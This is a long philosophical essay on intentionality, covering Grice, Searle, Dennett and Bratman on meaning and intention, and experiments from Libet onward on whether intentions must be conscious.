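In *The Primacy of the Intentional*, Chisholm states the general principle that words refer to things because people use them to express thoughts about those things, as his *Einhorn* example suggested. He had told Sellars much the same. *Thought, consciousness, and the given* (Rosenthal, 2025) quotes Chisholm's claim that thoughts would be intentional "even if there were no linguistic entities", though without thoughts nothing would be intentional.

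Sellars agreed that people say things because they think them, so thought comes first in what he called the order of being. But he held that we understand what a thought is by comparing it to speech, so speech comes first in the order of knowing.

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, which began as three lectures in London in March 1956, Sellars imagined ancestors who talk about the things around them and about what one another's words mean, but have no notion of a thought. One of them, Jones, notices that people often behave intelligently in silence. A woman might look up at dark clouds and bring in the washing. Jones supposes that something happened inside her that was like saying "it's going to rain", but without the sound. He uses this theory to explain his neighbours' behaviour, then teaches them to apply it to themselves. Eventually they can report their own thoughts without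 observing their own behaviour.

The story needs an account of what words mean that doesn't mention thoughts. According to Sellars, "*Hund* means dog" tells an English speaker that *Hund* does the same job in German that "dog" does in English. People who have mastered either word say it when they see dogs, infer from it that there is an animal nearby, and act accordingly. This is close to Peirce's dictionary example of "man" and *homme*. On this account, a thought about a dog is an inner episode that does a similar job. Chisholm doubted that anyone could explain what it is for a noise to mean something without mentioning what people believe or want to express.

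Rosenthal denies that we know what thoughts are simply by having conscious ones. On his view, a person can notice that her thought is about rain only if she already has the concept of a thought's being about something, and consciousness can't supply that concept by itself. In his version of the story, none of the ancestors' thoughts are conscious before Jones comes along. He argues that this is possible because some of our own thoughts are unconscious, as when the solution to a nagging problem suddenly occurs to someone who wasn't aware of working on it. But the inference from "some" to "all" is weak, since any runner in a race can finish behind another runner but they can't all do so.

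Jones's theory identifies thoughts by what they do, without reference to how they seem to the thinker. Chisholm's claim that words depend on thoughts doesn't involve how thoughts seem either, so someone could accept it and still hold, against Brentano, that many thoughts are unconscious.

### What Grice's speaker intends

If words get their aboutness from speakers, there should be an account of how. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, began with what one person means on one occasion. He set aside natural meaning, the sense in which a child's spots mean measles and Peirce's smoke means fire. If the spots mean measles, the child must have measles. But three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has miscounted and there are seats left. The rings have *nonnatural* meaning, which leaves room for error, and somebody means something by them.

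Grice imagines wanting Mr X to know that Mr Y has been too familiar with Mrs X. He draws a picture of the two of them and shows it to Mr X. *Grice on Meaning*, a University of Washington handout, splits his analysis into three intentions. Applied to the drawing, they are that:

1. Mr X should believe that Mr Y has been too familiar with Mrs X;
2. Mr X should recognise that the person showing him the drawing intends him to believe this;
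3. Mr X should come to believe it by means of that recognition.

Grice used other cases to show why intending to produce a belief was not enough for meaning. Someone who leaves B's handkerchief at the scene of a murder wants the detective to believe that B did it, but he doesn't mean by the handkerchief that B did it, and his plan depends on the detective not recognising his intention. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist. He wants her to believe that John is dead and to recognise that he wants her to believe it, but she can tell that John is dead just by looking at the head. A photograph of Mr Y with Mrs X would likewise make Mr X suspicious even if he came across it by accident, but the drawing will convince him only if he thinks that someone is trying to tell him something and not just doodling.

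The audience's recognition must also give it a reason for its response. Grice imagines a man who blushes whenever he recognises that someone is giving a special grunt in order to make him blush. All three intentions could be present, but Grice would not say that the grunt meant anything, because the man cannot control the blush.

Grice denied that his analysis filled our talk with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences", since people rarely formulate such intentions explicitly. We usually work out what someone intends from the context and from how people normally use the words, so when a man calls for a pump at a fire, we know he does not want a bicycle pump. Even a conscious plan does not settle what someone intends. A man may plan to throw a letter in the dustbin, find himself at the postbox with his hand raised, and conclude that he must have been intending to post it. On Grice's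 account, an utterance needs somebody who intends something by it, but the speaker need not have that intention consciously in mind at the time.

John Searle thought Grice's analysis was too broad. In *Speech Acts* (1969), he imagines an American soldier captured by Italian troops in the Second World War. The soldier wants them to think he is a German officer, but the only German he remembers is a line of Goethe's that asks whether the listener knows the land where the lemon trees bloom. He recites it, intending his captors to believe he is a German officer by recognising that he wants them to believe it. Searle denied that the soldier means "I am a German officer" by these words. A defender of Grice could answer that the soldier does mean this, although the sentence doesn't. The case is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to use speakers' intentions to explain what the sentence itself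 means, since the soldier's intention doesn't change its meaning in German.

### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle gave his own account of how speakers lend aboutness to sounds and gestures. He said that mental states have *conditions of satisfaction*. A belief is satisfied if it is true, and an intention is satisfied if the person carries it out. Suppose a man has arranged to raise his arm as a signal that the enemy is retreating. His intention to raise his arm is satisfied when the arm goes up because of that intention. He also intends the movement to have its own condition of satisfaction, which is that the enemy is retreating. If the enemy is advancing, he has succeeded in raising his arm, but the signal is false. If he had only been stretching, the movement would not have been about anything, so it could not have been true or false.

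On this account, the man can mean something by his signal without caring whether anyone believes it. Searle treated the intention to communicate as an addition to the intention to mean something, which makes it easier to explain how people can use words when they are alone. But the arm gets its aboutness from an intention that is already about the enemy, and Searle did not think this intention got its aboutness from anything else.

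Searle used thirst to illustrate the difference. A thirsty person's desire for a drink has what Searle called *intrinsic* intentionality, which corresponds roughly to original intentionality. A French sentence that means "I am very thirsty" has derived intentionality, because its meaning comes from how French speakers use it. Someone who says that his lawn is thirsty is only talking as if the lawn had a desire. Searle did not count this *as-if intentionality* as a kind of intentionality. If it were one, he thought, everything would have a mind, since we can say that water running downhill is trying to get to the bottom. He would have said that the torpedo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called intrinsically purposeful also had only as-if intentionality.

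Searle had already applied the distinction to computers in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He knows no Chinese, and he imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules, matching the characters by shape, and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. Since he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

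Some critics answered that Searle does not understand Chinese, but the whole system made up of him, the rule book and the paper does. Searle responded to this *systems reply* that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This reply assumes that if something inside Searle understood Chinese, Searle would too. But a part of a person can have features that the person lacks, such as weighing less than a pound. Perhaps the memorised rules make up a second thinker who shares his brain. That is hard to believe, but Searle's main evidence against it is that he doesn't seem to himself to understand anything, which is evidence about him and not about the second thinker. The example relies on how things seem to the man in the room, but it doesn't show that understanding consists in a conscious state.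 Searle later went further and argued that something is a computation only relative to an observer.

### Water, H2O and the unconscious

Searle's account so far does not require a state with intrinsic intentionality to be conscious. He argued for a link between the two in *Consciousness, Explanatory Inversion, and Cognitive Science* (1990), and again in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). His *connection principle* is that an unconscious state has intrinsic intentionality only if it is, at least in principle, accessible to consciousness. A woman in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, because she could think so consciously if she woke up. But many linguists and psychologists attribute rules to the brain that nobody could become conscious of following, such as those supposed to let children learn grammar. Searle denied that the brain had any such rules.

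The argument depends on what he called *aspectual shape*. We always think of a thing in some way and not in others. A man can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O, for example if he has never heard of H2O. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Every state with intrinsic intentionality has an aspectual shape, whether or not it is conscious.
2. No facts about neurons or behaviour, described as such, make a state a desire for water instead of a desire for H2O.
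3. While a state is unconscious, there is nothing to it except neurophysiology.
4. So an unconscious state cannot have its aspectual shape because of anything that is going on in it at the time.
5. But some neurophysiological states can cause conscious thoughts, which do have aspectual shape.
6. So an unconscious state has an aspectual shape, and with it intrinsic intentionality, only because it can cause a conscious one.

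Searle compared this with calling a substance poison. The liquid in a closed bottle is poison because of what it can do, even when it isn't harming anyone.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked, in *What Is the Connection Principle?* (1994), what it means for a state to be accessible in principle. Searle had allowed that repression or brain damage can stop a person from becoming conscious of a belief she has. It is unclear, then, why the ordinary wiring of the human brain could not stop everyone from becoming conscious of the rules of grammar. If a state counts as accessible because a surgeon could rewire the brain to make it conscious, almost any state might count. If that isn't enough, Searle must explain why an accident of wiring should decide whether a state is about anything.

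Searle replied that Fodor and Lepore had the wrong picture of the unconscious. In his view, it contains only features of the brain that can produce conscious thoughts, rather than mental states waiting behind a barrier, complete with their aspectual shape. This explains how a repressed belief differs from a rule of grammar. The belief is like poison in a tightly capped bottle, which is still poisonous, while the rule is like water in the same bottle, which never was. But we can tell a blocked power from a missing one in the bottle because we know the chemistry of poison, and nobody has comparable knowledge of the brain.

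Martin Davies questioned how much the argument would prove even if it succeeded. In *Consciousness and the Varieties of Aboutness* (1995) he distinguished several kinds of aboutness and argued that some of them do not depend on consciousness. A state in the visual system might represent an edge without drawing distinctions as fine as the one between a belief about water and a belief about H2O. Searle held that such cases involve only as-if intentionality. One of his examples was the reflex that keeps our gaze steady by turning the eyes as the head moves. The brain seems to be following a rule, but he thought there was just a mechanism. Yet the reflex can go wrong. When someone puts on strong new glasses, her eyes turn by the wrong amount and the scene slips across her retinas until the reflex adjusts. Searle could say that "wrong" only expresses our interest in steady vision, but she would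 have an interest in it even if nobody had ever studied the reflex.

Robert Van Gulick, in *Why the Connection Argument Doesn't Work* (1995), denied that Searle had shown that only consciousness could give a state its aspectual shape. A desire for water and a desire for H2O differ in how they combine with other states. For example, a man who wants water but has never heard of H2O will pass over a bottle labelled "H2O". Searle could answer that a man who wants H2O but can't read the label would do the same. He also insisted that he was asking what makes the state a desire for water, not how anyone could find out.

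Searle's argument has a difficulty even on those terms. He believed that neurons cause conscious thoughts and that conscious thoughts are features of the brain. A description of the neurons would leave out the aspectual shape of a conscious thought too, but he didn't conclude that the thought has none. So he can't conclude that an unconscious state lacks aspectual shape just because such a description leaves it out. Searle would say that a conscious thought also includes how things are from the thinker's point of view, and that an unconscious state has nothing of the kind. But he would then be assuming that only a conscious point of view can fix an aspect, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

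### A vending machine in Panama

Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, did not believe in intrinsic intentionality. In 1971 he had described what he called the *intentional stance*. Taking this stance towards something means working out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess computer does this when she expects it to protect its queen. She could instead predict its moves from its program or, with much more work, from its circuits. If the intentional stance reliably predicted what a thing would do, Dennett was willing to say that the thing had beliefs, and he denied that there was a deeper fact about what it really believed.

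In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) used the coin-checker in an American soft-drink machine, which he called a two-bitser, to find out where his opponents disagreed. A quarter puts the device into a state, Q, and the device accepts the coin. Some metal slugs also put it into state Q. The physics of the device is the same in both cases, and we call the second a mistake only because the people who built and own the machine want quarters.

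Someone then moves the two-bitser to Panama. The quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984 had a different design from American quarters, but American mints struck them from the same stock, and ordinary vending machines could not tell them apart. In Panama the machine is supposed to accept quarter-balboas, so it now makes a mistake when it accepts an American quarter. Its state now means something else, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

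It is less clear what the state means the first time a Panamanian customer buys a drink. Dennett, following Ruth Millikan, thought it depended on how the device got there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, its state already means that there is a quarter-balboa. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones will mean something once somebody notices that the device is useful and starts using it.

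When Dennett used a vending machine to discuss error, Fodor replied that the case was irrelevant because Searle was right that artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett (1993) explained in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* that he had chosen such a simple device so that everyone would agree that no deep fact settled what its states meant, and his opponents would have to say how more complicated cases differed.

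In one such case, Dennett imagines a man called Jones who thinks he sees a horse. Jones is then taken to a planet that has no horses but has "schmorses", which only trained biologists with special apparatus can tell from horses. When Jones sees a schmorse, he may wrongly believe that it is a horse, or he may have a new and correct belief that it is a schmorse. Dennett's opponents thought there must be a fact about which of these he believes, if either, however hard it might be to discover. Dennett thought that beyond a certain point there was no further fact to discover.

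Jones differs from the two-bitser in that the animal looks some way to him. But a horse would look exactly the same, so the look alone can't make his belief about one animal and not the other. Still, if his experience presents him with a large brown four-legged thing, that could be enough to rule out his thinking about a coin, whatever anyone wanted to use him for.

### The robot and its sleeper

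In Dennett's other example, a person wants to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie unconscious in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for more than 400 years, and distant descendants may not care enough to provide them. A fixed building could not move if someone decided to put a motorway through it, so the traveller builds a giant robot to carry the capsule.

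The robot must find energy, notice danger and make plans without help from the person asleep inside it. It may have to compete or ally with other robots carrying sleepers, and one of them might persuade it to abandon its own. It will need to keep track of its internal states, and it will be able to report what it takes them to mean. Some of its projects may last a century.

If no artefact can have more than derived intentionality, then the robot only acts as if it were planning and deciding, and its states are about things only because of the traveller's purposes. Dennett replied that if the robot's origin makes its intentionality derived, ours is derived too. He borrowed Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as "survival machines" for their genes. Our bodies and brains evolved because they helped genes to last, just as the traveller built the robot to keep a body alive. Dennett concluded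 that a shopping list someone has memorised has "no more intrinsic intentionality" than one she has written down.

His opponents could instead accept that the robot has original intentionality, or comes to have it. The philosopher Fred Dretske took a view like this, telling Dennett that an artefact could not have original intentionality when its makers first switched it on, but might acquire some by learning. Dennett objected that there is no sharp point at which a learner's training ends and the meanings of its states become fixed. Dennett also thought that if trial and error in one lifetime can give a state meaning, trial and error over many generations should be able to do the same.

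The robot's ability to turn against the traveller counts against treating its aboutness as borrowed. The robot could discover a lake that formed two centuries after the traveller fell asleep and go there for water, whereas a road map can't come to be about something that no mapmaker or reader has thought of. The traveller's purposes explain why the robot looks for water at all, but none of them concerns that lake.

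### Whether natural selection has a meaning to lend

Unlike the traveller, natural selection has no plan. Dennett saw the difficulty and asked, "How could the literal depend on the metaphorical?" He accepted that genes are stupid and that selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but he thought there were reasons for what it produces. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest because this wins it more of its foster parents' attention. The chick has no idea of this reason, and neither did anyone else when the behaviour evolved. Dennett held that a mindless process could produce creatures that have things in mind, which would stop the regress of each meaning depending on an earlier one.

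That may be right, but our thoughts would not be borrowing their content from selection. Searle's man with his arm in the air gives the movement a content that his intention already has. Selection has no mental states and no content to pass on, so it cannot give our thoughts derived intentionality in the usual sense. Our thoughts could still have original intentionality that evolution explains. Searle would object even to this. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he argued that the heart does pump blood, but that pumping blood is its function only relative to the value that observers place on survival. If he is right, evolution supplies no purposes on which to base an account of aboutness.

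Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, thought Dennett's comparison could work even without a plan if selection explained our aboutness in the same way that a programmer's design explains a computer's, but he doubted that it does. According to the philosopher Elliott Sober, selection only removes things. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a useful trait, and her brother, who lacks it, dies young. Her daughter has the trait because she inherited the mutation, and the brother's death makes no difference to that. Other philosophers, including Karen Neander and Nanay himself, think that selection over many generations does help to explain why individuals have the traits they have, so this objection depends on an open dispute.

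Nanay's other objection would apply even if Sober is wrong. If a heart is supposed to pump blood because selection favoured earlier hearts that pumped it, we need some way of telling which earlier organs were of the same type. Shape can't settle this, because fish and mammals have differently built hearts and some hearts are malformed. Shared ancestry can't either, because an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg have a common origin but are not the same type of limb. And if we define hearts as the organs with the function of pumping blood, we assume the function we are trying to explain.

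Dennett might avoid the circle by starting with one eagle's wing instead of classifying the organs first. He could go back through the eagle's last thousand generations of ancestors and ask what their corresponding limbs did that helped them reproduce. The answer would be flying, whatever we call the limbs. The choice of a thousand generations would be arbitrary, and with a much longer period the answer might be walking. Dennett would probably not have minded, since he thought functions were indeterminate in this way.

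Dennett's claims about original intentionality are harder to reconcile. He sometimes wrote as if people had only derived intentionality, and as if there were no original intentionality for anything to derive from. At other times he rejected the distinction between original and derived intentionality, but without that distinction our thoughts can't count as derived. He also said that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection "deserves the honor", even though by his own account natural selection represents nothing.

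Much of this makes sense as a conditional. If a history of serving somebody else's ends makes aboutness merely derived, then ours is derived too. If it doesn't, an artefact's origin can't show that it lacks the kind of aboutness we have. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a robot's states can't really be about anything just because engineers built it. It does not answer Searle's argument about consciousness, because things might seem some way to the traveller but not to the robot. Dennett would have denied that this was a separate question, since he went on to explain seeming itself as a kind of representation.

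The intentional stance also raises the question of whether anyone has to take it for a system to have beliefs. If the robot had beliefs only because some observer found it useful to say so, the observer would need beliefs first, and those would depend on another observer. Dennett's better answer was that the stance picks out a pattern that supports predictions and exists whether or not anyone notices it. The robot would go on avoiding floods and looking for fuel even if no one were left to describe it. Peirce had similarly said that a sign needs only a possible interpretant. But many patterns support predictions, including the path of water running downhill, and Dennett gave no sharp line between those that amount to having beliefs and those that don't, and thought it was a matter of degree.

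## Since 1957: can someone intend without its seeming so to them?

Grice's man at the postbox concluded from the position of his own hand that he must have been intending to post the letter. People rarely learn their intentions this way. A cook asked what she is doing can answer at once, without looking into the pan. This may suggest that part of intending to do something is that it seems to you that you are doing it or going to do it. On a rival view, an intention is a state that organises what a person does, whether or not she notices it.

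### Sawing Smith's plank

In *Intention*, published the same year as Grice's article, Anscombe identified intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the person's reason. The person can reject the question by answering that she didn't know she was doing that. In one of Anscombe's examples, a man knows that he is sawing a plank but may not know that it is oak or that it belongs to Smith. If he doesn't know that it is Smith's, his one action is intentional under the description "sawing a plank" but not under "sawing Smith's plank".

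Anscombe held that the man with the saw knows what he is doing *without observation*, much as people normally know how their limbs are arranged. Someone whose leg jerks as she falls asleep also knows without looking that it moved, even though the movement wasn't intentional. But she can't know in the same way what made it move, whereas the man can say why he is sawing.

An agent's knowledge of what he is doing also differs from an onlooker's. Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. If the man takes margarine and the detective writes "butter", the detective must correct his record. But if "butter" is on the shopper's own list, the mistake is in what he took, not in the list, and he should swap the margarine for butter.

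None of this requires a conscious state. The man who unlocks his office while rehearsing a phone call could say straight away that he is unlocking the door, so he has at least a representational seeming. Philosophers who follow Anscombe often allow that someone can know what he is doing without having a conscious belief about it.

A person may even do something intentionally without knowing that she is doing it. Donald Davidson described a man who is trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes and can't tell whether he is succeeding. If all ten come out, he seems to have made them intentionally without knowing that he was doing so. In a similar case from Kieran Setiya, someone recovering from paralysis tries to clench an anaesthetised fist behind her back. One answer is that both do know what they are doing, because a person can be in the middle of doing something that she will never complete.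 This answer works better for the copier, who can always go over the page again, than for the patient, whose fingers may not have begun to close.

She does know that she is trying. *How We Know What We're Doing* accepts that people know their own actions without observation, but denies that an intention is a belief about what one will do. Grice suggested in 1971 that we infer what we are doing from what we intend and what we know we can do. If so, the intention comes first, and a person could have the intention without drawing the inference.

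### The man who turns on radios

Intending something normally involves wanting it, at least in a thin sense, and some philosophers think wanting is a kind of seeming. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie compared desires to perceptions. A peach can look ripe to someone, and on this view, if she wants it, eating it also appears good to her. Sergio Tenenbaum defended a related view in *Appearances of the Good* (2007). His *Guise of the Good* (2013) sums up the family of theories it belongs to as the thesis that agents think everything they desire or pursue is in some way good.

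The main argument for these theories starts from the fact that wanting something can make it rational to pursue it. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across, though not in order to hear music or news or to break the silence. This disposition seems to give him no reason to turn the radios on. Quinn concluded that a desire must involve seeing something good in its object. Being disposed to do something may not even be enough for wanting to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Stampe's case of a tennis player who is disposed to double-fault but has no desire to.

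The comparison with perception fits temptation well. The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them, and a man who is sure he shouldn't smoke can still find the next cigarette appealing. But the comparison makes Quinn's argument harder to use. Someone who knows about the illusion has no reason to treat the lines as unequal, so it is unclear why an appearance of goodness that the smoker rejects should make smoking any more rational. *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?* contends that the argument supports a view of desires as closer to beliefs than to perceptual appearances. Shaw (2020), in *Desire and What it's Rational to Do*, argues that the existing versions of the theory don't explain how desires contribute to rational action at all.

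Critics also say the theory leaves no room for some familiar states of mind. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists weakness of will, depression and perversity. A depressed woman may be certain that seeing her friends would be good and still not want to see them. Tenenbaum could answer that it doesn't *appear* good to her, whatever she judges. But if appearing is a conscious state, the theory implies that parents in dreamless sleep don't want their children to do well. The theory is more plausible if a desire can be a lasting disposition to see something as good, though a desire still isn't an intention.

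### What raising an arm is like

Terence Horgan, John Tienson and George Graham link intention to experience more directly in *The Phenomenology of First-Person Agency* (2003). When a student raises her hand to ask a question, it seems to her that she is raising it, and that she is doing so for a purpose. If a doctor lifted her arm, she would just feel it going up. Horgan describes the student's experience as that of one's own behaviour as action. Bayne calls such states "agentive experiences" in *The Phenomenology of Agency* (2008).

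Even if acting has an experience of its own, some intentional actions might not involve it. Horgan and his colleagues could say that the man at his office door has the experience faintly, as he feels his shoes, and would notice it if asked. Brentano said much the same about a clock that someone barely hears. But if the man notices an experience of acting only when asked, the question may have produced it.

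The experience can also occur without the action. William James reported such a case in 1890. While a patient's eyes are closed, a doctor holds his numb arm still and tells him to raise it to his head. When the patient opens his eyes, he is astonished to find that the arm hasn't moved. This shows that the experience can't be what makes a movement happen. It doesn't separate the experience from the intention, because the patient did intend to raise his arm.

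### A train to catch

A woman decides on Monday evening to take the 7.40 train the next morning. She stops weighing up whether to go, sets an alarm and turns down an invitation to breakfast. Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions are for this kind of planning. On his account, an intention is a *planning state*. It controls what people do when the time comes, resists reconsideration in the meantime, and gives their further thinking something fixed to work from. They have to work out how to do what they intend, and they can't rationally combine it with plans they know are incompatible with it. Such states are useful because people can't deliberate well at every moment and need to coordinate with one another and with their future selves.

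At three in the morning, the woman is asleep and nothing seems any way to her, but she still intends to catch the train. Anyone who thinks that intentions are conscious states has to say that she stops intending to go when she falls asleep, or that she intends to go only because she would think of it if she woke up. Searle's connection principle implies the second, but on Bratman's account the intention already has a role overnight, because it explains why the alarm is set and why she won't have to decide again in the morning.

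Anscombe saw no sharp difference between doing something and going to do it, and some of her followers hold that the woman is in a sense already on her way to the station. Mistakes are a problem for this view. Someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route but takes a wrong turning is no longer taking the shortest route, though she still intends to. That is easier to understand if her intention is a state that guides her steps and can guide them badly.

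Bratman recognised that plans don't cover everything people do intentionally. He imagined a man playing two video games at once, one with each hand. The man tries to hit a target in each game, knowing that the machines are linked so that he can't hit both. If he hits the target on the left, he hits it intentionally. But he can't rationally intend to hit both, and he is no more committed to one than to the other. Bratman concluded that the man doesn't intend to hit either target, though he tries to hit each. So finding in an experiment that someone moved intentionally doesn't establish what they intended.

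### A flick of the wrist

The best-known experiment on whether intentions are conscious is reported in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983). It tested six students and got enough usable data from five. Each student watched a spot of light circle a dial every 2.56 seconds. After at least one full turn, she flicked the fingers or wrist of her right hand whenever she felt like it, then reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on her scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow change in voltage that comes before such movements. It doesn't show up clearly in a single trial, so the team averaged it over 40.

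In the main group of series where the students reported no planning ahead, the readiness potential began on average 535 milliseconds before the muscle became active, and the students dated the urge to 192 milliseconds before. The gap was wider when they had sometimes planned ahead, with averages of 1,025 and 233 milliseconds. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision to perform it.

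The students' reports were not very accurate. In other series, they were asked when they had actually moved, and they gave times that averaged 86 milliseconds before the muscle became active. They also reported feeling a faint pulse on the skin 47 milliseconds before it occurred. But these errors are small compared with the gap of more than 300 milliseconds, and correcting for the second would make the gap larger.

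It is less clear that the experiment recorded anyone *forming* an intention. Before the spot began to move, the students had already agreed to flick their wrists. *The performance of mind* (2026) makes this point, and argues that only their awareness of exactly when the movement would start came late. In Bratman's terms, the students had a conscious plan and left its timing to an urge. The experiment is therefore mostly about how people begin to carry out an intention.

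A less famous result bears more directly on whether someone can act intentionally without feeling that they are about to act. Three of the five students said that some of their movements, usually a few, had surprised them because they had felt no urge beforehand. They had still done what they agreed to do. But a brief urge is easy to forget, and the students were also busy watching a dial.

### Noise that looks like a decision

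Libet's averages included only stretches of brain activity that ended in a movement. Schurger, Sitta and Dehaene (2012) argued in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* that this could make random activity look like preparation. They proposed that activity in the motor system constantly fluctuates at random, and that a person in Libet's task moves when it happens to cross a threshold. Averaging many of these fluctuations, aligned at the moment of crossing, produces a smooth rise because each was rising just before it crossed.

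In their model, the activity *x* changes over a short time d*t* by

(*I* − *kx*) d*t* + random noise.

Here *I* is a constant push, which comes from the instruction to move at some point, and *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away. With *I* = 0.11 and *k* = 0.5, the push and the leak balance when *x* is 0.11 ÷ 0.5, or 0.22. The threshold is 0.298, which is 0.078 higher. At the model's noise level, *x* typically strays about 0.1 from its balance point, so an ordinary fluctuation eventually takes it over the threshold, without any earlier event that one could call a decision.

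Schurger and colleagues chose these values to fit how long volunteers waited before moving. The same values then reproduced the early part of the average readiness potential in 14 people almost exactly. In a second experiment, a click at an unpredictable moment told the volunteers to press a button at once. When they responded fastest, the voltage had already shifted in the half-second before the click, compared with when they responded slowest. The shift can't have been preparation for the click, because they couldn't predict it. In the model, responses are fast when the activity happens to be near the threshold already.

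If this is right, the start of the readiness potential isn't an unconscious intention, and Libet loses his main evidence that the brain decides about a third of a second before the person does. Crossing the threshold is a better candidate for the brain's decision to move now, and it happens at about the time people report the urge. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* notes that a conscious decision could coincide with the crossing, but asks what the decision would contribute if the timing is random.

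### Asking people before they act

Libet's students recalled their urges after moving, whereas more recent experiments interrupt people before they move. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) asked 24 students to press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds. If a tone sounded before they pressed, they were to hold still and say whether they had already been preparing to press. They said yes on 27 per cent of these trials and no on 40 per cent. They pressed the key anyway on 24 per cent because it was too late to stop, and were unsure on the rest.

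The readiness potential was much the same before a "yes" as before a "no" in the 20 students who had a measurable one. The data favoured no difference over a difference by about 11 to 1. Earlier researchers had found a difference, and Gavenas and colleagues found one too when they counted trials on which it was too late to stop as "yes" answers. In the best-fitting model they tried, people answer on the basis of their brain activity in the 200 milliseconds *after* the tone, so the question helps to create the answer.

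Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Touch-typists, 23 in one experiment and 28 in another, typed as many words as they could think of from a category such as animals. Sometimes a tone sounded between words, and they were asked whether they had been about to type the next one. The closer the tone came to the estimated start of the next word, the more likely they were to say yes. Yes and no became equally likely about 1.1 seconds before typing in the first experiment and 1.3 seconds in the second, though the uncertainty was large (0.4 to 1.8 seconds in the first). Activity like the readiness potential was also stronger before a "yes".

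The difference between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. A typist can check whether a word has come to mind, while someone who presses a key on a whim has nothing similar to check. This makes typing more like ordinary intentional action, but it also lets a typist answer "yes" because they had thought of "giraffe", which may not mean they intended to type it. The teams also used different baselines for their recordings. Huang and colleagues measured voltages relative to the last hundredth of a second before the tone, and Gavenas and colleagues relative to a period more than two seconds earlier.

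Both experiments concern knowing that one has an intention. Huang and colleagues draw on Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett's idea that preparation for an action passes two thresholds. After the first, a person will report an intention if someone asks. She notices it unprompted only after the second. If so, Libet's students were timing the second threshold. For most of a second before that, a person could have an intention that doesn't yet seem any way to her, although she could become aware of it at any moment.

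### Posting a card without seeing the slot

A person can be unaware of much of what carries out her intention. In 1988 carbon monoxide poisoning damaged the brain of a 34-year-old woman whom researchers call DF. She could still see colours and textures, but could not recognise shapes or tell an upright line from a slanted one. Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues tested her with a slot that they could turn to different angles, and reported the results in *Nature* in 1991. She did little better than chance when they asked her to hold a card at the same angle as the slot, but when they asked her to post the card through it, she turned the card the right way as she reached out, nearly as accurately as people with normal vision.

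Later researchers disagreed about how much of DF's skill depended on vision alone. Thomas Schenk reported in 2012 that she no longer adjusted her grip to an object's size when touch gave her no information about that size. Robert Whitwell and colleagues replied in 2014 that she did adjust her grip as long as there was an object to touch at the end of her reach, even if that object was always the same size. These tests involved grasping and do not overturn the original result with the slot.

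DF knew that she was posting a card and meant to do it. She wasn't aware of the angle, which some part of her brain must have registered to guide her hand. Her case is therefore good evidence that people can carry out an intention using information they aren't conscious of, but not that they can have the intention itself unconsciously. It also fits Anscombe's account, since DF knew her action under the description "posting the card" but not under the description "tilting it to the left". Most people likewise couldn't say how far apart they hold their fingers when they reach for a cup.

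### Mistakes about one's own doings

A person can feel that she intended something when someone else brought it about. In 1999 Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had 51 students each share control of a computer mouse with a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. The two moved a pointer over a picture of small objects, stopping every half-minute or so, while the student heard words through headphones. On some trials the partner forced the pointer to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The student then rated the stop on a scale from 0 (she had allowed it to happen) to 100 (she had intended it). Ratings averaged roughly 60 when she had heard "swan" one or five seconds before the stop, and roughly 45 when she had heard it 30 seconds before or one second after.

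Wegner took this to support his theory that people infer that they willed an action when a suitable thought comes just before it. The experiment does show that a sense of having intended something can be wrong, and that the timing of the thought affects that sense. But ratings near the middle of the scale suggest that the students were unsure, which is reasonable when two people are pushing the same mouse. And a mistaken sense of authorship on forced trials doesn't show that intentions fail to cause actions on other trials, just as the Müller-Lyer illusion doesn't show that people never see lengths correctly.

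*Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what the sense of intending responds to. It describes a man whose arms and legs were paralysed. An implant in his motor cortex detected when he intended to close his hand, and a stimulator then made the muscles of his hand close it around a ball. The researchers could also move his hand when he hadn't intended it, or detect his intention and leave the hand still.

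When the hand stayed still, neurons in his motor cortex began firing, on average, within about 14 milliseconds of when he said his intention had begun, though the method was accurate only to within about 120 milliseconds. So his reports tracked real neural activity. But he dated his intentions about 200 milliseconds earlier when no movement followed than when one did, so what happened after he formed an intention affected when it seemed to him to have begun. He was only one person, studied after years of injury and training, and his reports of when his hand moved were also almost half a second early.

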